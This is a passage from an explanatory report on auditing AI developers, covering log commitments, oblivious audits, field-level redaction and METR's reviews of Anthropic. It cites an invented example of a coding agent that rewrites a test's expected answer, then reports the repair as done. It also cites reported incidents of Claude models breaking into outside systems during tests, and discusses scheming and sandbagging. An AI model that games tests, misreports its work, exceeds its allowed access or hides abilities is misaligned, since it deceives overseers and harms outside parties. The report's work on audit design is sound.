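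But this check would also confirm the misleading package from which the developer had dropped the 10,000 runs that timed out, because the auditor cannot draw a run that the commitment does not cover. The auditor therefore needs an equivalent of Colorado's manifest, such as the computing provider's list of containers, and must compare its total with the commitment's before the draw.

An election auditor also has the advantage of paper ballots that voters marked without the voting machine, whereas the developer's auditor has logs that the developer's own software wrote. For some runs, that auditor can look for a similar record in the customer's code repository, which shows what the agent changed.

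### When the auditee can see the questions

Logs are fixed once the developer has committed to them, but a live system can change in response to an audit. Reuters described such a case at the end of 2025, based on internal documents from Meta. According to Malay Mail's version, *‘Not findable’* (2026), Japanese regulators were upset by the number of scam advertisements on Meta's platforms, Facebook and Instagram. The company feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

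The regulators were using Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements, as a simple test of how well the company was dealing with scams. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to search for scams. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". One memo recorded fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the rules. Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" that it also used in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand.

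Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that this was not misleading, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He also said that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. The deletions probably protected some users, but they also made the searches useless for measuring fraud, because a regulator using those search terms would find almost nothing whether a thousand other scam ads remained or a million. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission said its own investigation had found "millions of these deceptive advertisements" on Facebook and Instagram, according to CNA's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026).

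A regulator could have avoided the problem by sampling ads at random instead of relying on search terms. If Meta had to commit every night to a list of all the ads it had shown that day, the regulator could draw a few hundred the next morning and count the scams.

### How few answers need to change

In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate how easily a company can pass an audit when it knows the questions. They consider a model that makes yes-or-no decisions and measure its demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions.

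Suppose a lender's model approves 36% of applicants in one group and 30% in the other, a gap of 6 percentage points, and the auditor allows a gap of at most 5. The auditor sends 400 applications, 200 from each group. Changing one answer moves a group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so the lender can hide the excess by changing two answers.

The auditor can try to catch this with canaries, which are questions whose honest answers it already knows, for example because it asked them earlier through the public service. If the lender changes m of n answers and the auditor has k canaries, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

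1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

Here q is the chance that the lender fails to recognise a canary. If q = 0.8 and the lender changes two answers out of 400, the auditor catches the lender 2% of the time with five canaries and 18% of the time with 50.

### Hiding the questions in a larger set

Godinot and colleagues propose an oblivious audit, in which the company does not know which of its answers the auditor will read. The two sides agree on a candidate set of, say, 2,000 questions. The company answers all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor then picks 400 at random and fetches only those answers by private information retrieval, a way to read a database entry without revealing which one. For each one, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the position it wants and 0 everywhere else. The company's computer multiplies the database by this list without decrypting it and returns a result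 that only the auditor can decrypt. Each query took about a millisecond for a database large enough to hold a million yes-or-no answers.

Because the lender no longer knows which 400 answers matter, it has to alter answers across all 2,000. With 1,000 applicants in each group, its options look like this:

| What the lender does | Answers changed | Share changed | Chance that 50 canaries catch it |
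|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the 400 questions and hides the excess | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 18% |
| Does not know them and brings the overall gap down to 0.05 | 10 of 2,000 | 0.5% | 18% |
| Does not know them and removes the gap altogether | 60 of 2,000 | 3% | 70% |

Ten changes are a gamble, because the gap in a random 400 will be above 0.05 about half the time. A lender that wants better odds needs a safety margin. Godinot and colleagues give a formula for the number of changes that lets it pass with probability 1 − δ:

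m = (d − t + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n_min)) × N_min

where d is the true gap, t is the tolerance, and n_min and N_min are the sizes of the smaller group in the audit set and the candidate set. The square root is the safety margin. For a 95% chance of passing, it comes to 0.21 in this example, which is larger than the whole gap, so the most the lender can usefully do is remove the gap.

Godinot and colleagues say that their protocol forces a dishonest company to make this many changes, but their proof shows only that this many are enough. A company willing to take a risk can make fewer. The table also shows that a larger candidate set does not by itself make cheating easier to detect, because detection depends on the share of answers changed. The improvement comes from the extra changes that a cautious company makes.

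This matters for the experiments, which used records of credit card customers, criminal defendants and posts on Twitter. Godinot and colleagues assumed that a company wanted to hide half of its gap, calculated how many answers it would change, and put that number into the detection formula. Some of the results for 50 canaries were:

| Data and groups compared | Changes, known questions | Changes, hidden questions | Detection, known | Detection, hidden |
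|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Defendants, by gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card customers, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Twitter posts, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The share of changed answers roughly doubled in all seven comparisons. Each time, the number of changes matched that of a company that hides half its gap when it knows the questions and removes the entire gap when it does not. The doubling therefore follows largely from the assumption about how cautious the company would be. No real company or research team tried to beat the system. The figures for Twitter posts are very low because the smaller language group made up only 8% of the data, so a few changes were enough to shift its average. Drawing equal numbers from both groups would make this kind of cheating harder.

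For a single audit, the simpler commit-then-sample method gives much the same protection as private retrieval. Once the company has committed to all 2,000 answers, it cannot change them, even if the auditor openly names the 400 it wants. Private retrieval is useful when the auditor wants to reuse the questions, because the company never learns which ones the auditor looked at or which were canaries. Neither method stops a company from altering answers throughout the candidate set before it commits. An enclave-based double-blind test goes further by hiding the questions altogether.

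### Why the auditor's knowledge has to stay private

Canaries work only if the company cannot recognise them. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of this point. In the paper's setup, the auditor checks whether a company's answers are fair and whether they are plausible, meaning close enough to an honest model's answers. The auditor judges plausibility using prior knowledge, such as a set of past cases with known correct outcomes.

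If the company knows what the auditor knows, it can always pass. It looks for a set of answers that is both fair and plausible, and submits that instead of its model's real answers. Such a set must exist, because otherwise the auditor would know that the company was unfair without doing an audit. A public dataset is therefore a poor basis for catching manipulation, however accurate it is. If the auditor keeps its data private, the company has to guess what will look plausible. Its best approach is to change as few answers as possible, and the auditor has some chance of noticing the changes.

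The auditor of the coding agent could gather private knowledge of its behavior by giving it a few dozen repair jobs through ordinary customer accounts in August, then including the same jobs in the formal test in September. If the agent rewrote tests in August but behaves perfectly on the same jobs in September, the developer needs to explain the difference. The agent may have improved or acted differently by chance, so the auditor should ask which version served the customer accounts and run each job several times. The auditor must not reuse jobs that it has already shown the developer.

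### What more data can and cannot replace

Auditors often have to bargain for access to a model, and a developer that refuses access may offer more data or computing time instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested when this trade makes sense. They trained small neural networks to do three audit tasks, and varied how much of the model each network could access, how many queries it had and how large the network was.

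The first task was to estimate the fairness gap of a simple classifier. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing network was large enough to use them. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's answers.

In the second task, a developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different question, and the auditor had to spot these false responses. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by the chance that it would rate a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the auditor saw only the model's final yes or no, its score stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it had. The auditor's score rose by 0.08 on average when it could see the model's raw score, and by a further 0.11 or so when it had access to the model's internal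 layers.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the models' internal layers scored 0.90. With access to one layer, it scored 0.98 on the same number of transcripts and 0.92 on only 100. But detectors that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on averaged only 0.67 on other kinds, and more training data often made this worse.

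The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, so the exact figures may not carry over to a coding agent. The manipulation task also gave the auditor no outside knowledge of the right answers. An auditor with good canaries can catch false answers without seeing inside the model.

Still, the results suggest that an auditor estimating how often the coding agent tampers could reasonably accept several thousand more randomly chosen logs instead of access to the model's internals. But if the auditor doubts that the reported answers are genuine, more answers from the same developer will not help, and it should insist on deeper access or on records from someone else.

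## Redacting evidence while showing what was removed

An auditor who has read 300 logs will want to publish some of their contents, and the developer will often have good reason to keep parts private. With the right kind of commitment, readers can check that a published log is genuine apart from its marked gaps. But they cannot tell whether a gap matters, so they need a statement from someone who has read the missing text.

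### Two kinds of withholding

A developer can withhold evidence from the auditor, or show the auditor everything and withhold some of it only from the public. If the published version of run 31,207 lacks the customer's name, the auditor still knows who the customer was and can confirm that the run took place. But if the auditor's copy lacks the changes to the test file, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent tampered with it. Evidence that the auditor never sees is missing, so the agreement's rules for gaps should apply to it.

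It is easy to confuse limits on what an auditor may see with limits on what it may publish. In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave six METR researchers roughly the access its own staff have, and news reports described the limits differently. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as things that staff may not share with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists much the same categories as things METR may have to leave out of its publications. Both may be true, but the limit on sharing is more serious, because METR cannot judge the importance of something it has not seen.

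### Good reasons that can also serve as cover

Developers usually redact evidence to protect personal data, security or trade secrets. A coding agent's logs may contain names and email addresses from customers' files, which the developer has a duty to protect. But the developer could also use one email address as a reason to withhold a whole log that shows tampering.

Security is a good reason to hide a weakness that attackers could exploit, at least until the developer has repaired it. But a developer could give the same reason for hiding a weakness it does not intend to repair, so a security redaction should have an end date. Trade secret claims are harder to judge. A developer could plausibly call its harness settings confidential, but those settings include the time limit that removed 10,000 runs from the package.

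The auditor should compare each redaction with the reason for it. If the reason covers only a name, the developer should remove only the name. This is practical only if the developer has stored the log so that it can remove one part and the auditor can still check the rest.

### Removing one field from a log entry

If the harness hashes a whole log entry at once, deleting the customer's name changes the hash, and a reader cannot tell an honest redaction from a forgery. The harness can avoid this by committing to each field separately. Reilly (2026), in *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, uses this formula:

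c = H(n || 0 || s || 0 || v)

where n is the field's name, v is its value, s is a secret random salt and each 0 is a separating byte. Including the name stops the developer from presenting the value of one field as the value of another. The field hashes then become the leaves of a small Merkle tree.

Suppose the entry for run 31,207 has four fields, and the developer removes the customer's name before publication. With each hash shortened to four invented characters, the entry looks like this:

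| Field | Value | Field hash | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Replaced the expected answer in a test file | 5e0c | Value and salt |
| Customer | Harbour Dental | b97a | Hash only |
| Result | All tests pass | 27d4 | Value and salt |
| Run | 31,207 | e1f8 | Value and salt |

The root of the entry is

H(H(5e0c || b97a) || H(27d4 || e1f8))

A public reader hashes the three visible fields and combines the results with b97a, the hash of the redacted name, to compute the root. An inclusion proof then connects this root to the one the developer gave an outsider in September. If the developer had changed "replaced" to "read", the first hash would differ and the root would not match. A court that later needs the customer's name can ask for the name and its salt, hash them together and compare the result with b97a, so the developer cannot name a different customer.

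Each field needs its own salt. If all four shared one, the developer would reveal that salt when publishing the action, and a rival could then use it to test a list of possible customers against b97a. Reilly requires at least 128 random bits for each salt and forbids reuse. As with any commitment, the agreement should also fix each salt's exact length.

The developer also has to divide the entry into fields before computing the hashes. If the customer's name and the action are in a single field called "details", the developer cannot remove one without the other. An audit agreement should therefore specify the fields before the runs begin, and put information that may need protection in separate fields from information that bears on the claim.

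### The draft behind the formula

Reilly designed this format for a company's inventory of its AI systems, not for logs of individual runs. In the draft's main example, a company registers a customer support assistant and conceals ten facts about it, including the regions where it processes data. When a customer asks which regions process its data, the company reveals only two of the ten, the regions and the subcontractors that handle the data. The customer checks the values against their hashes, the hashes against the record's root, and the record against the register. Reilly warns that without the last check, the customer knows only that someone signed a value.

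The company's signed reply also contains the customer's name, but this does not make every leak traceable, contrary to Reilly's claim. A customer could pass on only the values, salts and hashes, which are enough for anyone to check and would be identical for every recipient.

Like Kamimura's proposal for audit logs, Reilly's document is an Internet-Draft, which has no status as a standard. It expires on 17 February 2027, and according to its opening notice, such drafts should be cited only as "work in progress". The "Standards Track" label in its heading is the status Reilly intends for it, which the IETF has not granted. Reilly is the only author and relies on seven of his other drafts, including one that defines the outside timestamps. An auditor can reasonably borrow the formula, which combines well-established methods, but should not treat the draft as an authority.

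### What the gaps give away

A redaction can reveal part of what it hides. A black bar over a name shows roughly how long the name is, which may be enough to identify one customer among a few dozen. A hash avoids this because it has the same length whatever it covers.

The position and number of gaps can reveal more. Suppose the developer's staff add a "reviewer's note" field only to runs with tampering. If the developer publishes all 60,000 entries with every note removed, readers can count the 900 gaps and work out the tampering rate. Reilly points out that timing can leak information too, since a burst of entries about suspended systems suggests an incident before anyone has announced one. He recommends giving every record the same fields, even when some are empty, and publishing entries in batches on a fixed schedule.

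These measures also hide patterns that might help the public spot a misleading redaction, such as many fields removed close together just after the developer switched models. The auditor should therefore see the unpadded record and report the number and kinds of fields the developer removed, and the reasons for removing them.

Evidence should also show missing answers as missing. When METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative in its summary of a staff survey.

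### Erasing personal data from a permanent log

Privacy law can require a company to delete personal data, but an audit log is useful because nobody can delete anything from it. Reilly proposes destroying the value and its salt, including any backups, and leaving the hash in place. The company then adds an entry that identifies the erased field, the time and the legal basis, but not the person who requested the erasure. Auditors can still verify the log, although nobody can open that field again.

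Erasure does not affect copies that others received earlier. Reilly also warns that people may still guess a value drawn from a short list, such as a country, but only if a copy of the salt survives, for example with an auditor.

Reilly knows of no jurisdiction that has settled whether deleting personal data but keeping its salted hash satisfies a legal duty to erase, and advises companies to keep personal data out of the permanent record. The coding agent's log could instead identify each customer by a random number, with the matching names in a separate file that the developer can delete.

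For an auditor, erasure is more serious than redaction because it is final. The agreement should require the developer to notify the auditor before erasing any data from a log under audit, so that the auditor can read the data first where the law allows. Otherwise a developer could use a privacy request to destroy the record of a tampered run.

### What METR says about redactions

A redaction statement is an auditor's published statement of whether removed material mattered to its conclusions. METR has developed the practice mainly through its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it judged the company's redactions by four criteria, after comparing the full report with the version for publication. METR's *Review of the Anthropic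 Sabotage Risk Report* applied the same criteria in March 2026 to a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, which had five redactions:

| Criterion | What METR assessed | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The nature and extent of the redactions | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
| Justification | Whether it agreed with the stated reasons | Mostly, though "public safety" should have read "public safety and operational security" in one case |
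| Balance | Whether the company's interests outweighed the public's interest in transparency | Yes in all five cases, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Whether a redaction affected METR's substantive disagreements with the report | The removed text had no large influence on its conclusions |

Anthropic gave "intellectual property protection" as the reason for four of the redactions. METR accepted the label but noted that one of those passages contained no intellectual property, only commercially sensitive information. Without such details, a reader cannot tell whether a label was chosen carefully or for convenience.

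An auditor can also ask for a substitute for redacted material that matters to readers. In the 2025 review, METR thought readers needed to know how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between certain models. It recommended summarizing the redacted material, and Anthropic added some details to the public report. METR considered the remaining redactions on this point appropriate and said they were the only ones material to its assessment.

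The four criteria cover only text that Anthropic wrote and then removed, not what it told METR in private. In the March review, private answers led METR to drop two objections and downgrade a third. One dropped objection concerned the model's greater willingness to help with AI safety research. Anthropic explained the cause to METR, but readers of the review learn only that the explanation was good enough. METR says it did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each piece of this private information in its report.

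A summary can also leave out information without any redaction. Anthropic reported that none of 16 surveyed staff believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR pointed out that five had first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. A redaction statement would not have revealed the omission, because the original answers weren't redacted and Anthropic had published them in another document.

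Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report after reading METR's draft review, and METR then removed two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions of the report and recommends the earlier review to readers because it covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. This is good practice because an auditee that corrects its report during an audit can otherwise seem to have been right from the start.

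### The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

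The companies had no right to approve that text. METR sent them a draft one week before publication as notice, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR had less independence in some earlier work. For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether, though METR was free to tell the public that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if the review never appeared.

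The Frontier Risk Report lacked that safeguard. A company could withdraw unannounced until it had approved some of its information for publication, so it could have read an unfavourable private report and then left. Readers cannot tell whether any company did so and therefore cannot infer anything from a company's absence from the report. METR could have prevented this by naming the participants at the start.

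The report's redaction statement says that the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes it. This qualified statement directs readers to specific gaps instead of claiming there are none. METR acknowledges that deciding which redactions were important enough to mention was subjective. The companies also removed some interesting supporting details that METR did not consider important enough to note.

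METR openly says that its need for good relations with AI companies influenced its acceptance of these terms, including the option to leave silently, as well as its smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out such claims is sound only if the same rule applies to flattering ones. METR stands by its conclusions, but says future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

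### When most of the best evidence is missing

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was responsible for much of the speedup. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

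The redactions also limited how precisely METR could report its estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz regretted that Anthropic had removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR reported seeing no evidence of bottlenecks large enough to stop further progress, but readers cannot check how it reached that conclusion.

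Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is plausible, and Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing an awkward finding while Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slowdown. But outsiders still cannot tell whether each redaction was necessary. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing a commitment to the full text and opening it once the details are out of date. A second evaluator could also read the full text in confidence and check that it was the version METR had written.

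A company can also remove uncertainty from its published reports. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

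The amount a company removes may depend more on the subject than on its formal powers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing. The terms for METR's work have varied widely:

| METR's work | What the company could do | What METR said about redactions |
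|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | Redact or veto | It reworded one minor point, which did not affect its major conclusions |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Withhold non-public information or leave silently | Nothing else important was missing beyond what the text noted |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Redact or veto | There were none |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence was missing |

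The October 2026 agreement on staff-level access should strengthen METR's position in future. Infobae reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications and can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings.

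### The review of Claude's break-ins

Anthropic has also engaged METR to investigate four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes the terms Anthropic announced on 9 September 2026. METR would have broad access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it.

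According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, it discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no further incidents of similar severity. An outside check of that result would be valuable because Claude was judging the behaviour of Claude models.

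The eight weeks ended on 4 November if they began with the announcement. METR published its acceleration assessment the next day, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the assessment was separate from METR's investigation of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published findings from that investigation by early December 2026.

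## Organising evidence so that reviewers can judge it

Even without redacting anything, a developer can keep reviewers from finding what matters, because a log that nobody has time to open is of no use to an auditor. The auditor can guard against this by requiring that readers be able to trace any sentence in the summary to the records behind it within minutes. Who writes the summary also matters, because most readers will read nothing else.

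### Truthful reports that few people can follow

*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2022) describes a laboratory game in which senders had to report their private information truthfully but could choose how complex to make the report. A sender who held the number 2 might, for instance, write either "2" or a long sum that comes to 2. Senders chose complex reports more than half the time, and this benefited them because receivers made systematic mistakes in assessing those reports. The result departs from economic models of disclosure, in which sceptical readers punish silence, so a rule that everyone must report truthfully should leave nothing hidden.

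Complexity can serve an auditee better than silence does. Take a test result x that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose a share s of readers give up on a complicated report and assume the average, 0.5, while the rest work out the true result. The readers' average opinion is then

(1 − s)x + 0.5s

A complicated report raises readers' average opinion of any auditee whose result is below the average of 0.5, however few readers give up on it. Those who give up assume the result is 0.5, while careful readers learn the true result. If one reader in ten gives up, an auditee with a result of 0.2 gets an average opinion of 0.23. Silence benefits fewer auditees. When half the readers are sceptical, it helps only those with results below 1/3.

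A developer has a reason to write clearly if complexity counts against it, as a missing log does. The audit agreement could require the auditor to treat a summary sentence as unsupported if a competent reader cannot trace it to its records within 15 minutes.

### The 737 MAX and its scattered documents

Aviation regulators have had to work with evidence that was hard to piece together. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after the MCAS software had activated and the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, had moved far out of position. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities to review how it had certified the flight controls.

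According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the FAA received information about MCAS in fragments that went to disconnected groups, which made it difficult to recognise what the software could do. Many of the documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. The team believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a separate paper on this new use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have identified the danger that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

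The safety assessment had also fallen behind the software. It covered revision C of the requirements, which had values only for high speeds. Boeing added low-speed values in revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the assessment needed no update.

Scattered documents were only part of the problem. Boeing also kept important assumptions in internal papers and gave the FAA a summary, and information about MCAS was removed from the draft manual for flight crews before certification. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, while the Boeing organisation that handled approvals on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500 people. But the documents were scattered because Boeing reused old ones, which is an ordinary way to save work, and an AI developer could scatter its evidence in the same way without meaning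 to hide anything.

Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA refuse any functional description that an applicant had split among several documents. They would accept a safety analysis in several documents if these were well organised and assessed the function as a whole. An auditor of the coding agent could apply the same rule to the time limit that removed 10,000 runs. If the reader has to combine a configuration file, a note about a software change and a footnote to find out what the limit did, the auditor should send the package back.

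### From one sentence to four log entries

A package is easier to judge if it has four layers, each of which a reader can open from the one above. For the tampering rate, they might look like this:

| Layer | Contents | Rough reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One page with the rate, the definition of tampering, the dates and the strongest contrary evidence | 5 minutes |
| Argument | The steps that lead to the rate, and what would make each step fail | 30 minutes |
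| Evidence | The files, methods and checks behind each step | 2 days |
| Raw record | All 60,000 logs | 10,000 hours |

Suppose the first page contains this sentence: "In September, the agent tampered with tests in 900 of 60,000 runs (1.5%)." The sentence links to a four-step argument that the 60,000 runs are all the runs from that month, that they used the model customers received, that 900 of them fit the registered definition of tampering, and that people have checked the labels.

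The third step links to the file of labels, whose hash begins 62cc. It contains one line per run, so the reader's software can recount the 900 in a second. The reader then picks a run from the list, perhaps 31,207, and opens the entries that earned it the label:

| Entry | Where the recorder captured it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | Connection to the model | The agent asks to edit the test of the date function |
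| 58 | File store | The expected answer changes from 1 March 2026 to 29 February 2026 |
| 59 | Container | All tests pass |
| 60 | Connection to the model | The agent reports that it has repaired the function |

2026 had no 29 February, so entry 58 settles the matter. An inclusion proof connects the log to the root a917, which an outsider has held since September, so the reader knows that nobody has changed the entries since then.

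The evidence a sentence should link to depends on what it claims. One authenticated log is enough to support "the agent sometimes rewrote expected answers". A count needs the whole list and evidence for the denominator, because a reader who sees only run 31,207 learns nothing about the other 899. A claim that something never happened, such as "no run copied a customer's passwords", is the hardest to support because no single log can show it. It should link to a description of the search, the set of logs searched and an estimate of how much such a search misses.

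Each link should also contain the hash of the version it refers to. In the 737 MAX case, such a link would have made it obvious that the safety assessment covered revision C and the aircraft had revision E.

Developers report a model's tests in a system card, which can omit even basic details. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave "barely any details" about an internal test of hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), not even the number of questions. Without that number, a reader cannot tell how much of a difference between two scores might be luck.

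A developer can also curate the evidence by linking its argument only to the records that support it. Software can list every item in the agreed inventory that no step of the argument cites. If that list includes the analysis of the timed-out runs, the auditor knows to read it next.

### What AuditWeave does and what its tests leave out

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small open-source library that records such links as the work happens. It sorts events into six types: a source, a retrieval of material from it, a transformation of data, an inference by a model, a decision, and an attestation by a person who has reviewed an earlier event. Each event names the earlier events it depends on, and a hash chain protects both the events and the links. In the invented case, the logs would be sources, the labelling program's work would be a transformation, and "900 of 60,000" would be a decision.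 A reviewer who selects the decision sees every event it depends on, listed in reading order with one line each, and a note on whether the chain is intact.

Nakrani tested speed and tamper detection. Recording an event took about 22 millionths of a second, compared with 0.24 millionths for adding it to an ordinary list. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds, and tracing everything that led to the last event in a chain that long took 0.11 seconds. In 2,000 trials, Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted events, and the software detected every change, as any working hash chain should.

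The library is meant to help reviewers, but no reviewer took part in the tests. The software can produce a trace of 100,000 lines in a tenth of a second, but a person reading one line every three seconds would need 83 hours to get through it. A designer who links "900 of 60,000" to every log separately will create a similarly long trace. Linking it to the single file of labels, as in the worked example, keeps the trace short.

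The library also assumes that the program using it records events honestly, including the links between them. If the developer's code never connects the count to the 10,000 runs that timed out, the chain will still pass verification and the trace will look complete. Nakrani leaves lodging the chain's last hash with an outsider to future work.

A more useful trial would give two groups of auditors the same evidence, with several errors in it, but include the links for only one group. Comparing how many errors each group found, and how long it took, would show whether the links help.

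### Arguments that gather only support

The second layer, the argument, has a long history in safety engineering. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It breaks one large claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. This helps a reviewer see which step is weak and what would follow if it failed.

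A developer who sets out to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. This confirmation bias can affect honest people as much as dishonest ones. A diagram of claims and evidence may make the problem worse, because a labelled box looks finished.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument's first premise is that causing such harm would require both the stealth of a top human expert and basic situational awareness, roughly an understanding of the model's own circumstances. The second is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities, as tests suggested. The conclusion follows from the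 premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true.

The first premise relies on a smaller claim, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its support for this claim "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers looked for both but found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. A reader who stopped at the label would have thought the evidence had been provided.

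The reviewers then looked for counterexamples and found two failures that caused large losses without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

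These examples are less decisive than they look, because whether they count as severe harm depends on the definition. DeepMind had not defined the term in its safety case, so the reviewers used their own definition, which includes losses above $1 billion. The CrowdStrike losses pass that threshold, but the Knight Capital losses do not. In other work, DeepMind described severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and by that standard possibly neither example counts. The reviewers were right to ask for a definition, since nobody can test a claim about severe harm without one.

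On the second premise, Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim the argument needed, that the model lacked the abilities in actual use. DeepMind also had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a decision or had written it as research, and the reviewers held it to the stricter standard for decisions. They praised the company for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise, and said the argument's gaps reflected the state of the field.

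### A section the auditee does not control

The reviewers' main defence against confirmation bias was to try to show that the system was *not* safe to deploy, an approach they took from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. They wrote three counter-cases, or structured arguments against the original: one against the reliance on tests, one against the reliance on human oversight, and one about the lack of any evidence on how the company managed safety as an organisation.

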